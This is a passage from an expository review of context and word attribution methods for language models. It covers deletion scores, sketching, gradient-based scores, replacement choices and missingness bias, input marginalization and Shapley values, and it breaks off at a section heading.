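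**Hierarchical search** removes whole paragraphs first, keeps only the highest-scoring ones as a shorter context, and then removes single sentences from that context. For ten paragraphs of five sentences each, ordinary leave-one-out needs 51 runs. Hierarchical search that keeps two paragraphs needs 11 runs on the full context and 11 on a context one fifth as long, which is about a quarter of the computation. It can miss an important sentence if the paragraph scores low, for example because another sentence in it makes the response less likely. This seems to have been rare in the data tested. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores had a correlation of 0.97.

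**Smaller stand-in models** reduce the compute needed for each run. The large model writes the response, and a small model from the same family computes how probable that response is with and without each sentence. On HotpotQA, the correlation with the large model's scores was 0.94 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion. These correlations may slightly overstate the agreement, because a few sentences usually have very large scores while most score near zero, and agreement on the large ones is enough for a high correlation. A more cautious option is to use the small model to shortlist sentences and the large one to score them. A ten-sentence shortlist from the 8-billion-parameter model included 85% of the sentences with exceptionally high scores in the large model.

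Together, these methods made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so that scoring a response could take a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. The approximation looks good enough for showing a user which passage supports an answer, but using a smaller model as a stand-in is riskier for claims about what a particular model has learned. A large model may have learned a fact in training that a small one can only get from the context. The small model's score for that passage would then exaggerate how much the large model depends on it.

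### Estimating all the deletions together

Caching and stand-ins speed up leave-one-out but don't guarantee how small the error will be. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved that, under an assumption about the model, the number of evaluations needed to estimate the effect of every deletion doesn't grow with the length of the prompt.

They replace the choice between keeping and deleting with a dial. Token i has a weight wᵢ, where 0 leaves it in place, 1 removes it, and values in between weaken it by reducing how much the other positions draw on it. The model's output φ then varies smoothly with the dials, and one can write it as a series:

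φ(w) = φ(0) + Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ + Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + higher-order terms

Turning only dial i to 1 gives φ(0) + aᵢ + Aᵢᵢ + …, which is the output without token i. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in a network, finds all the aᵢ in one pass. The table A is harder to compute because it has n² entries, and the later tables have many more, although leave-one-out needs only the diagonal entries, such as Aᵢᵢ.

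Random numbers get around this. A single pass can multiply the table A by any list of numbers g without computing A. Suppose there are two tokens and A has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the wanted values are the diagonal entries, 3 and 2. With g = (1, 1), the product is (4, 3), and multiplying each entry by the matching entry of g leaves (4, 3). With g = (1, −1), the product is (2, −1), which becomes (2, 1). The averages are 3 and 2. The off-diagonal entries cancel because their signs vary at random, while the diagonal entries keep the same sign. Liaw and colleagues use random complex numbers, which make the same method work for the higher-order terms. They also estimate how noisy each token's result is and run ordinary deletions for the noisiest tokens.

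The guarantee requires stability, which means that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. If ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the coefficients of order r, the condition is

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ for every order r ≥ 1 and every B > 0

The proof uses B = 4, so the bound shrinks by a factor of four with each further order, and a few orders are enough. Because the sum covers all the tokens, the assumption also limits how many of them can have large effects on the output. For a stable φ, the algorithm estimates every value to within an error proportional to ε, with probability 0.99. It needs on the order of √(log(1/ε)) / ε evaluations, or n if that is smaller.

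They also proved that no method restricted to the same kind of evaluation can do better by more than a constant factor. The proof uses a φ that consists only of the second-order term, with a random table A. Each evaluation gives only a couple of products of A with chosen lists of numbers, so after too few evaluations many diagonal entries of A remain unpredictable. This lower bound does not apply to methods that use the model's internal structure.

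For now, this is mainly a theoretical result. With the constants in the proof, ε = 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, the algorithm needs more than 110,000 evaluations, so the guarantee would save runs only on prompts with more tokens than that. Each evaluation also takes more computation than an ordinary run because it computes derivatives of several orders. The constants are probably far larger than necessary, but the experiment is too small to show by how much. It used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and one prompt with 12 short passages, the seventh of which contained the answer. Liaw and colleagues deleted the seventh passage directly and sketched the other 11. The estimated size of the terms fell over the first four orders, as stability would require, and the estimates varied less than those from an earlier kind of sketch. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and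 note that deleting all 12 passages one by one might have been faster.

### Gradients as a substitute for deletion

The cheapest alternative stops at the first-order term. The gradient of the output with respect to a word's vector gives the effect of a tiny change in each of its numbers. Multiplying each number by its derivative and adding up the results gives a first-order estimate of what would happen if the whole vector went to zero:

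f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) ≈ ∇f · xᵢ

Multiplying each word's vector by the gradient of the output with respect to that vector estimates the effect of deleting the word. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for all the words together. The estimate is exact if the output is linear in the word's vector. Arras and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to add two numbers hidden in a sequence, and both this product and full deletion recovered the two numbers almost perfectly.

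The gradient estimate is wrong when the output curves between the full input and the input without the word. Suppose the log-odds are 5, which is a probability of 0.993, and the word contributes 6 to them. The probability curve is nearly flat there, so the gradient estimate is that removing the word would lower the probability by only 0.04. Removing it would actually lower the log-odds to −1 and the probability to 0.27, a fall of 0.72. At a probability of 0.50, where the curve is steepest, the estimated fall is 1.5, which is more than any probability can fall. Measuring log-odds instead would remove both errors in this example, but the layers inside a network have similar flat and steep regions, which remain whatever output scale is used.

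*Jacobian Scopes* is a recent version of the approach for next-token models. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, start from the vector y that the network computes just before its output probabilities. The Jacobian Jₜ is the table of derivatives of y with respect to the vector of input token t. They choose a direction v in the space of y and score the token by the length of vᵀJₜ, which is the largest effect along v, per unit of change, that a tiny change to the token's vector could have. One backward pass gives the scores of all the tokens. The choice of v determines what the scores explain:

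- Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the raw score of one chosen output token.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y alters the whole probability distribution most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself, which controls how sharply the distribution peaks.

These scores differ from deletion scores in three ways, even without any error from curvature. First, a length is never negative, so a token that opposes the output can score as high as one that supports it. Second, the score reflects the most effective change in any direction, whereas deletion moves the token's vector in one particular direction, which may barely affect the output. Third, deletion is a large change, while Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores describe the network only near the actual input.

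They still found that the scores identify tokens that matter to the model's predictions. On six models and two datasets, they set the vectors of the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. Fisher Scope or Temperature Scope did significantly better than the best older gradient method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. A lower summary score means a larger fall. For the smallest Llama model on one dataset, the score was −1.32 for both Scope methods, −1.28 for the product of gradient and input, and −0.26 for random tokens. All the gradient methods therefore did far better than chance, and the differences between them were small.

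This test removes many tokens at once, so it gives little information about whether a single token's gradient score is close to its deletion score. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel tested this more directly by comparing exact leave-one-out on the large Llama model with several methods that need less compute. Their approximations, which delete text but use smaller models and fewer runs, came closer to the exact scores than gradient size did. Gradients are therefore a sensible way to pick candidates from a long input, but there is little reason to use them for a short question, where full deletion takes only a few runs.

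## What stands in for the removed word

The formula for a deletion score includes f(x without part i), but a model cannot process a question with a hole in it. To remove "youngest" from "Where is the youngest teacher from?", an experimenter has to give the model some other complete input. The score is therefore really

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x̃)

where x̃ is the question with a replacement for word i. The replacement can be nothing, with the gap closed up, but "Where is the teacher from?" is still a different question, which the model processes like any other. Two experimenters who choose different replacements make different comparisons, and they can get different scores for the same word in the same model.

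### Six ways to remove "youngest"

| Replacement | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "Where is the teacher from?" |
| Unknown-word token | The question with a token for "some word outside the vocabulary" in fourth place |
| Mask token | The question with a token for "fill in this blank" in fourth place |
| Zero vector | The question with zeros instead of the numbers that represent "youngest" |
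| Blocked attention | The whole question, but no other position can use the fourth |
| Likely words | Several questions, such as "Where is the new teacher from?", whose outputs the experimenter averages |

Cutting the word out works well here, because the shorter question is good English and has nothing to do with age. Cutting "the" works less well, because it leaves "Where is youngest teacher from?". *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids cutting words because doing so shifts the later words and requires tokenizing the shortened text again, which may split the text differently.

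Liu, Yang and colleagues used the unknown-word token, which avoids that shift. But a model that splits rare words into pieces almost never needs such a token, so it has had little chance to learn what the token means. Many next-token models don't have one at all. The token also shows that a word, probably an adjective, stood between "the" and "teacher".

The mask token appears constantly in BERT's pretraining but usually not in its fine-tuning, so Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) left it out of their comparison in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. The mask token is a more natural choice for diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked positions throughout their training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats it as the diffusion model's learned representation of "no information at this position".

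A vector of zeros may not be a neutral replacement, because it normally matches no word in the vocabulary and so the network was not trained on it. "Zero" can also refer to a token. When Kim and colleagues write that earlier methods replace a word with zero, they mean token number 0 in BERT's vocabulary, which is the padding token.

In a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and current language models, each position draws information from other positions through attention. Blocking attention to "youngest" hides the word without changing the positions of the others. The block has to cover every layer. Otherwise, "teacher" could take in information from "youngest" in an unblocked layer and pass it on. Blocking also increases the attention given to the remaining words, because the weights have to add up to 1. If "teacher" drew 50% of its information from "youngest", 30% from itself and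 20% from "where", the last two shares become 60% and 40%.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, separate two effects of setting word vectors to zero. In one version of their test, the network recomputes its attention weights after the change, and in the other it keeps the weights from the original run. When the weights are fixed, the output changes mainly because the word's content is gone. Recomputing them adds a second effect, because the network also draws differently on the remaining words.

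A second language model proposes likely words to fill the gap. Every input is then a normal question, but each new word brings its own meaning. For example, "oldest" fits the gap as well as "youngest" does, and both words refer to the age column.

### When the damage itself changes the score

Most of these replacements produce out-of-distribution input, meaning text unlike anything in the model's training data. The score may then fall because the input is strange, even if the model made little use of the missing word.

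Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a sentiment classifier that labels every ungrammatical sentence negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece." positive, but labels "It's a ." negative. Almost any word whose removal breaks the grammar, whether or not it expresses an opinion, will get a high score in a positive review. The same kind of word will score zero in a negative review, because the label was already negative.

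The teacher question could have the same problem. Suppose the probability of the age column is 0.95, and falls to 0.40 when a mask token replaces "youngest" and to 0.75 when one replaces "is". "Is" has nothing to do with age, so its score of 0.20 probably measures damage. Some of the 0.55 for "youngest" may be damage too, but we can't tell how much from these numbers.

Kim and colleagues report that a classifier gave the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with the padding token lowered this to 0.890. The comma therefore scores 0.09 in probability and 1.75 in log-odds, although it expresses no sentiment.

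Deleting words can also leave a model's confidence high when it should fall. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important remaining word from an input for as long as the model gave the same answer. One of their models, which answered questions about a paragraph of text, kept its correct answer to "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" when only the word "did" remained, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The shortened questions averaged 2.3 words. People scored 32 out of 100 on them, compared with 81 on the originals.

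In another example, the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" and the paragraph gave both teams' practice sites. Removing "Broncos" made the question unanswerable for a person but hardly changed the model's confidence. Feng and colleagues argue that a low deletion score for "Broncos" is right in this case, since the model made little use of the name. The scores become harder to trust as more words are removed. In a question about a company that won free advertising, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after just one other word was removed.

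Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because ordinary training does nothing to lower a network's confidence on nonsense input. They trained the models further to spread probability over many answers when the input was one of these fragments. Accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same (77.4 before and 78.0 after), and the shortest fragments that preserved an answer grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The networks were older than BERT, so the figures may not hold for current models. But the study and the comma example together show that damage can raise or lower a deletion score, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not remove the problem.

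### Why strange inputs matter if the change is real

One could reasonably object that the score is a true fact about the model, since the experimenter changed only one word and the output changed as a result. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that the cause of the drop is unambiguous for a single trained model. They object to how people interpret the score.

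People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. Hase and colleagues imagine someone who trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then scores each word by replacing it with a mask token. Each score is the difference between the model's output for the word and its output for a lone mask. The training data for the task contained no masks, so the output for the mask depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers used to initialize the classifier. Another training run with different random numbers could give different scores even if the model learned the same things about the words. Hase and colleagues call such scores "socially misaligned" because they don't contain the kind of information people expect.

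This seems to be the best account of the problem. It also suggests training several copies of a model from different random starting points to check whether a word's score stays the same.

### Covered patches in photographs

The clearest evidence that a replacement can determine a prediction comes from images. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of photographs and recorded how ResNet-50, a convolutional network, classified them. It labelled a picture of a flatworm a "crossword puzzle", a "jigsaw puzzle" or a "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. When they blacked out a random half of every picture, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "carton". They named this tendency missingness bias. The crossword label fits a picture with black squares in it, so the network was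 still classifying the image it received.

Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by using a vision transformer, which processes patches as tokens. They left out the tokens for the covered area while the others kept their position codes, much like blocking attention to a word. The transformer kept its original prediction for longer as patches were removed, and when the prediction changed, the new one was usually related to the old. Its predictions for half-empty pictures were not concentrated in a few classes.

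The bias made some explanations useless. LIME scores each region of a picture by removing many random sets of regions and fitting a simple model to the resulting outputs. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours. The top-ranked regions for one colour matched those for another little better than random choices would. Covering the top-ranked regions changed the predictions about as fast as covering random ones. Training ResNet-50 on pictures with half the patches missing reduced the bias.

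Deleting a word can leave an odd gap in a sentence, and a language model can react to that gap just as ResNet-50 reacted to black squares. This can happen even though words, as Jain and colleagues note, are easy to remove, unlike objects in a picture.

### Comparing replacements in BERT

Hase and colleagues compared five of the six replacements, all but the unknown-word token. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on film-review sentiment and on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. They removed the same tokens under every replacement, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the replacement.

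Blocking attention and using the mask token gave the highest accuracy, beating the third-best method by up to 5.5 percentage points. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on film reviews, and cutting tokens out was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa. Substituting likely words was often more than 10 points behind the best method. Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a stand-in for how normal the inputs are to the model, which is reasonable for the other four methods but doubtful for likely words. If a language model fills half the gaps in a review with plausible words, the review may end up expressing the opposite opinion, and a classifier that correctly follows the new text will lose accuracy even if the input is normal to it.

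Their main remedy, which they call counterfactual training, is to include damaged inputs in training. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label but with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. This improved accuracy on damaged inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacements, but it lowered accuracy on normal inputs by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The test in which researchers delete the top-ranked words and retrain the model relies on the same idea.

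Counterfactual training suits someone who is building a classifier and wants trustworthy explanations of it. It is less useful for testing whether a pretrained model had already linked "youngest" to age, because the extra training produces a different model, whose scores are only indirect evidence about the original.

### Correcting the outputs of a frozen model

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a much cheaper correction, called MCal, that leaves the model's weights alone. They measure missingness bias by how far damage shifts the overall frequencies of the predicted classes:

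bias = Σ q(c) · ln( q(c) / p(c) )

Here p(c) is the share of normal inputs that the model assigns to class c, q(c) is the same share for damaged inputs, and the sum runs over all classes. If a model splits normal inputs 50–50 between two classes and damaged ones 80–20, the bias is 0.19. The bias is 0 if the shares don't change.

MCal replaces the model's raw scores z for a damaged input with Wz + b. The matrix W and vector b are trained on pairs of normal and damaged inputs to make the corrected output on the damaged input match the model's own prediction on the normal one. With four classes, there are only 20 numbers to learn, and every local optimum of the training problem is also a global one. Sridhar and colleagues recommend learning a separate correction for each level of damage, because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing.

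They tested MCal on medical data. The bias fell from 0.170 to 0.009 on one of three image datasets, and from 0.102 to 0.00002 on one of three datasets of numerical records. For text, they used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on two sets of medical exam questions and replaced words with the made-up string "UNKWORDS". Training the model further on questions with replaced words still left biases of 0.170 and 0.152. They report that MCal often did better than this retraining, and conclude that the bias is often a superficial feature of the outputs that can be corrected without changing the network.

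This is good evidence that damaging a question shifts predictions in a consistent direction, and that a simple formula can undo the shift. It is weaker evidence that the corrected scores of individual words are right, because class frequencies can match even when many individual predictions are wrong. The training goal also assumes that a damaged question should get the same answer as the original, which is false whenever the missing word was essential.

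For a model with a single yes-or-no output, the correction usually can't change the ranking of words within a sentence either. Suppose the log-odds that the question refers to age are 3, and fall to 1 without "youngest" and to 2 without "is". If the correction adds 1 to the log-odds for every damaged input, the deletion scores change from 2 and 1 to 1 and 0. The zero for "is" is an improvement, but the order is the same, because adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number preserves it. With three or more classes, the order can change. Even then, the formula doesn't depend on which word is missing, so it can't correct for some deletions damaging a sentence more than others.

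### Replacements in next-token models

Next-token models have no natural blank. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how strange different replacements look to Gemma-2b, a small model from Google. They computed how improbable the model found each damaged film review and counted it as out-of-distribution if it was more improbable than 99% of the original reviews. They used two versions of the model, one fine-tuned to classify the reviews and one trained to follow instructions in general. When they chose the words to replace by their deletion scores, the shares of out-of-distribution inputs were:

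| Replacement | Fine-tuned | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Erased words | 2.3% | 32.8% |
| Unknown-word token | 1.8% | 97.3% |
| Mask token | 0.5% | 93.3% |
| Blocked attention | 0.1% | 62.6% |
| Words written by another model | 0.9–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

The damage hardly affected the fine-tuned version, but the instruction-trained version assigned a low probability to nearly every review with a special token. Mask tokens are among the worst choices here, although they were among the best for BERT in Hase and colleagues' experiment.

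There are two reasons not to apply these percentages directly to single deletions. The procedure replaces between 10% and 50% of a text's tokens, which is often far more than one word. The measure probably also penalizes special tokens twice, because a token that never occurs in normal text makes the whole review improbable even if it doesn't change the model's prediction. Still, the table is a reason to doubt the claim in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) that replacing "green" with a mask token in "He is a green hand" introduces no out-of-distribution effects in large language models. Whether it does must depend on how each model learned to treat the mask token.

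Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues repeated their test of Jacobian Scopes with padding tokens instead of zero vectors to check whether the choice of replacement affected the results. One of their methods again came first, or tied for first, in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The ranking against older methods stayed the same for the Llama and Qwen models. They avoided the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, because these can become attention sinks, positions that attract a lot of attention whatever the text is about. The exception was Qwen, where the padding token is also the end-of-text token.

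The result is reassuring about comparisons between methods, but it gives little information about single words, whose scores could change a good deal while the average ranking of methods stays the same. For a short question to a next-token model, deleting the word is a sensible default if the remaining sentence reads naturally. Trying a second replacement takes only one more run per word, and a high score under both is better evidence that the word matters than a high score under only one.

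### Filling the gap with likely words

Harbecke and Alt and Kim and colleagues independently proposed the same way of avoiding damaged inputs. They replace the output for the missing word with an average:

f(x without i) ≈ Σ p(w | rest of the sentence) · f(x with w at position i)

The sum runs over the words w that could fill the gap, and BERT supplies their probabilities. Kim and colleagues call this input marginalization. They include every word with a probability above 0.00001 and compute the difference in log-odds. Harbecke and Alt instead sample 100 words according to their probabilities and compute the difference in probability.

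In Kim and colleagues' sentence with the commas, BERT gave "a" a probability of 0.009 as a substitute for the second comma, and "not" a probability of 0.002. The classifier's output was 0.977 with "a" and 0.457 with "not". Substituting "not" changes the output a lot, but its probability is so low that it has little effect on the average, so the comma no longer looks important. Across 500 sentences, words that people had marked as neutral averaged a score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with the padding token.

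Harbecke and Alt found that the choice greatly affected the scores. The correlation between their scores and those from cutting words out was 0.60 on a task like SNLI, 0.52 on film reviews and 0.25 on judging whether sentences are grammatical. The low figure for grammar is unsurprising, because cutting a word often changes the correct answer on that task. In the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", only their method rated "forced" as important. The review is still plainly negative without that word, but BERT sometimes suggested "warm" or "beautiful" in its place, and either one made the classifier almost certain that the review was positive.

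Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, reran input marginalization on three datasets and concluded that it was no better than cutting words out. Their main objection follows from the formula. The original word is usually one of the candidates. If its probability is p, and f′ is the average output over the other candidates, the score in probability is

f(x) − [ p · f(x) + (1 − p) · f′ ] = (1 − p) · ( f(x) − f′ )

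The factor 1 − p comes from BERT, not the classifier. In a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons", BERT predicts "hot" with probability 0.9997, so "hot" can score at most 0.0003 however much the classifier depends on it. When Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's final layer with random numbers, the scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero all three times they tried it. Such words are common, as BERT predicted the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset.

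Pham and colleagues also found that the original evidence for input marginalization was partly circular. Kim and colleagues had tested their scores by replacing the top-ranked words with BERT's suggestions and measuring how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. When Pham and colleagues ran this test on film reviews, input marginalization again did better, scoring 0.492 against 0.507 for cutting words out, where lower is better. When the test cut words out instead, cutting did better, scoring 0.424 against 0.473. Each method therefore did better on the test that removed words the same way it did. Cutting also agreed more closely with the words that people had highlighted as important, although people's choices need not match what a classifier uses.

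Pham and colleagues doubt that deleting a single token does much damage. It lowered accuracy by only 3.5, 4.9 and 1.1 points on the three datasets, while removing about half the tokens, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. This is a fair argument for worrying less about short edits than about long ones. But accuracy misses changes in probability that leave the label the same, such as the 0.09 drop from the comma in Kim and colleagues' example.

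Recognizing that the two methods measure different things resolves much of this disagreement. Deleting a word compares the sentence with the same sentence without it. Averaging over likely words compares the sentence with what a reader would expect in that position, and so measures what this particular word adds to the context. Suppose BERT assigns a probability of 0.2 each to "youngest" and "oldest", and 0.3 each to "new" and "head". A text-to-SQL model gives the age column a probability of 0.95 with either of the first two words, and 0.05 with either of the others or with no word at all. Deletion gives "youngest" a score of 0.90. Averaging gives it 0.54, because 0.4 of BERT's probability goes to "youngest" itself and "oldest", which also refers to age.

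For word-to-concept linking, comparing with an absent word is usually more useful than averaging. In "Where was George Washington born?", a language model can easily guess "Washington" from "George", so averaging would give "Washington" a score near zero even though it is half of the name. Averaging is better for explaining why the model treated this question differently from similar ones.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) extends the averaging method to next-token models, which can't fill a gap directly. It uses Bayes' rule to compute a weight for each candidate replacement from the probabilities of the model under study. A candidate's weight is its probability after the earlier words, multiplied by the probability of the later words with the candidate in place, and scaled so that the weights add up to 1.

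Suppose that after "Where is the" a model gives "train" a probability of 0.010, "new" 0.004 and "youngest" 0.001. The probability that "teacher from?" comes next is 0.00001 after "train", 0.002 after "new" and 0.004 after "youngest". If these were the only candidates, their weights would be about 1%, 66% and 33%. "Train" was the most likely candidate at first, but it is very unlikely given the later words. The method doesn't need a second model, but scoring one token requires evaluating every token in the vocabulary as a candidate. Shilpika and colleagues tested it only on small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and on seven prompts.

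Their study also offers a partial answer to Pham and colleagues. For each token they report the entropy of the candidates, which is low when the context allows few words and high when it allows many. If a token scores near zero and its entropy is low, the model could have guessed it, so the score doesn't show whether the model used it. If the entropy is high, many other words could have stood there and on average would have made the response about as probable, so the token probably didn't matter. In the newer models, most near-zero scores came from low-entropy tokens, while GPT-2 and GPT-Neo had more from high-entropy tokens.

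## Words that duplicate or depend on one another

The question "What is the age of the youngest teacher?" refers to the column age twice, once by name and once through "youngest". Suppose a model gives a probability of 1 that the question refers to age if either word is present, and 0 if both are missing. Deleting either word leaves the other, so the probability stays at 1 and both deletion scores are 0. Leave-one-out therefore gives no sign that any word in the question refers to the column.

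Names cause the opposite problem. Suppose a model links "Where was George Washington born?" to the first US president only if both "George" and "Washington" are present. Deleting either word lowers the probability from 1 to 0, so each word scores 1. The scores add up to 2, but deleting both words lowers the probability by only 1.

For word-to-concept linking, the error caused by duplicates is much worse, because the links disappear altogether. Both words of the name do refer to the president, so two high scores are correct, and the excess matters only to someone who reads the scores as shares of a total. Longer inputs often contain duplicates because search systems tend to supply overlapping passages. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) imitates this by adding near-copies of passages to a prompt, and reports that methods that score each part separately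 fail in such cases. Knowledge in the model's weights can also duplicate the text. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found in *Cited but Unused* that removing passages was a weak test of whether an answer came from them or from memory.

### Causes with backups

Theories of causation face the same problem. In the 1973 paper "Causation", David Lewis started from the idea that one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. A deletion score applies much the same test to words. The test fails when two marksmen fire at once and either shot alone would have killed the victim, because by this test, the death depends on neither.

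It also fails when one cause produces the effect before another can. In an example Lewis discussed later, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her throw was clearly the cause, but without it, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Similarly, a model could use "age" and "youngest" together, or use "age" and fall back on "youngest" only when "age" is missing. Every combination of deletions could give the same outputs in both cases, so telling them apart would require looking inside the network.

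One influential response, from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, is to ask whether the outcome would depend on the event if something else were also different. In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern used this idea to define an event's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. "Youngest" gets 1/2 because one must first remove "age", while "George" gets 1 because the outcome already depends on it. This measure seems better than a deletion score for finding links, since it is above zero for duplicates and still separates them from pairs of words that are both needed. It is hard to compute for a long text because it requires searching over sets of words.

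### Averaging over every order

The most common remedy in machine learning is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are words, and v(S) is the model's score when only the words in the set S remain. One starts with no words, adds them one at a time in some order, and records how much the score changes when word i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

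φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i, n is the number of words, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the words in S come before i.

With two words there are only two orders. If either word is enough, whichever comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each word comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2. If both words are needed, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1, and the average is again 1/2. The two values now add up to the full effect of 1 in both cases, but they no longer distinguish the cases. A model in which each word independently contributes half the score gives the same result too:

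| How the words act | Deletion score of each | Effect of each when added alone | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Each contributes half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For two words, the Shapley value is the average of the other two columns. Someone who knows only that "youngest" has a value of 1/2 can't predict whether deleting it would leave the output unchanged, halve it or reduce it to zero. Reporting the two columns separately would be more informative and would take no extra runs with two words.

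*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) uses the same idea for models that receive two inputs, such as an image and a text. It runs the model on each input alone and checks whether each answer matches the one the model gives with both inputs. If both match, either input was enough, and if neither matches, the model needed both. A run with neither input would be useful too, because a model that could guess the answer without any input would also give two matches.

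Exact Shapley values require a run for every subset of words, which is 256 runs for the eight-word question and far too many for a long document. The usual shortcut is to sample random orders. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, give a bound on the resulting error. If scores lie between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 − δ every estimate from M random orders is within

√( 2 ln(2n/δ) / M )

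of the true value. For ten sentences and 95% confidence, the 50 orders they use guarantee an error of no more than 0.49, which is nearly useless as a guarantee. Getting it down to 0.1 takes about 1,200 orders. Actual errors are probably much smaller, since the bound covers the worst case.

They avoided running a language model for each subset by training a small network to estimate how useful a set of sentences is for answering a question. They also used this network to compare Shapley values with leave-one-out. On ordinary benchmarks, leave-one-out was faster and could be more accurate, because it involves no random sampling. In a constructed example with repeated evidence, leave-one-out greatly underestimated the importance of the repeated sentences. Shapley values therefore seem worth the extra computation mainly where one expects duplicates.

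### What complete attributions can't reveal

Shapley values are popular partly because they satisfy conditions that sound desirable. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two of these conditions, completeness and linearity, together prevent an attribution from reliably answering many questions about a model. An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values satisfy both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input.

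Suppose two lending models take a credit score as their only input. Both give a probability of 0.5 to an applicant with a score of 600, and both average 0.5 over the baseline population. Near 600, the first model's output rises with the score and the second's falls. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for both, so the applicant can't learn from it whether a higher score would help. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

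The theorem concerns any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two ways a model might behave near an input, such as rising or falling. Call the rule's lowest chance of being right specificity for models that behave the first way, and sensitivity for models that behave the second way. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss does equally well, with a value of 0.5 for both. The proof assumes that the models include simple functions made of straight pieces, which neural networks can represent, and that the baseline includes values away from the input.

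The theorem covers the worst case, so attributions might still work better on the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on tabular data and images, training ten networks per dataset. Shapley estimates and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, and at identifying inputs that had little effect. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

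The theorem does not apply to plain deletion scores because, although they are linear when the replacement is fixed, they are not complete. In the two cases above, they add up to 0 and 2, while the full effect is 1. They also directly measure how the model's behaviour changes when a particular word is swapped for a particular replacement. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this general approach of deciding which change matters and then running the model on inputs with that change. The exemption covers only the replacement tested, so a deletion score for "youngest" doesn't show what the model would do with "tallest" in its place, which would require another run.

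The theorem's published proof is for continuous inputs, but Bilodeau and colleagues state that it would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A position in a sentence can hold any word in the vocabulary, so the theorem should cover Shapley values for words when the question is about substituting one word for another. If the only options are keeping a word and deleting it, the theorem is not needed, because the two-word cases already prove that equal Shapley values can go with opposite deletion effects.

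### Phrases in sampled surroundings

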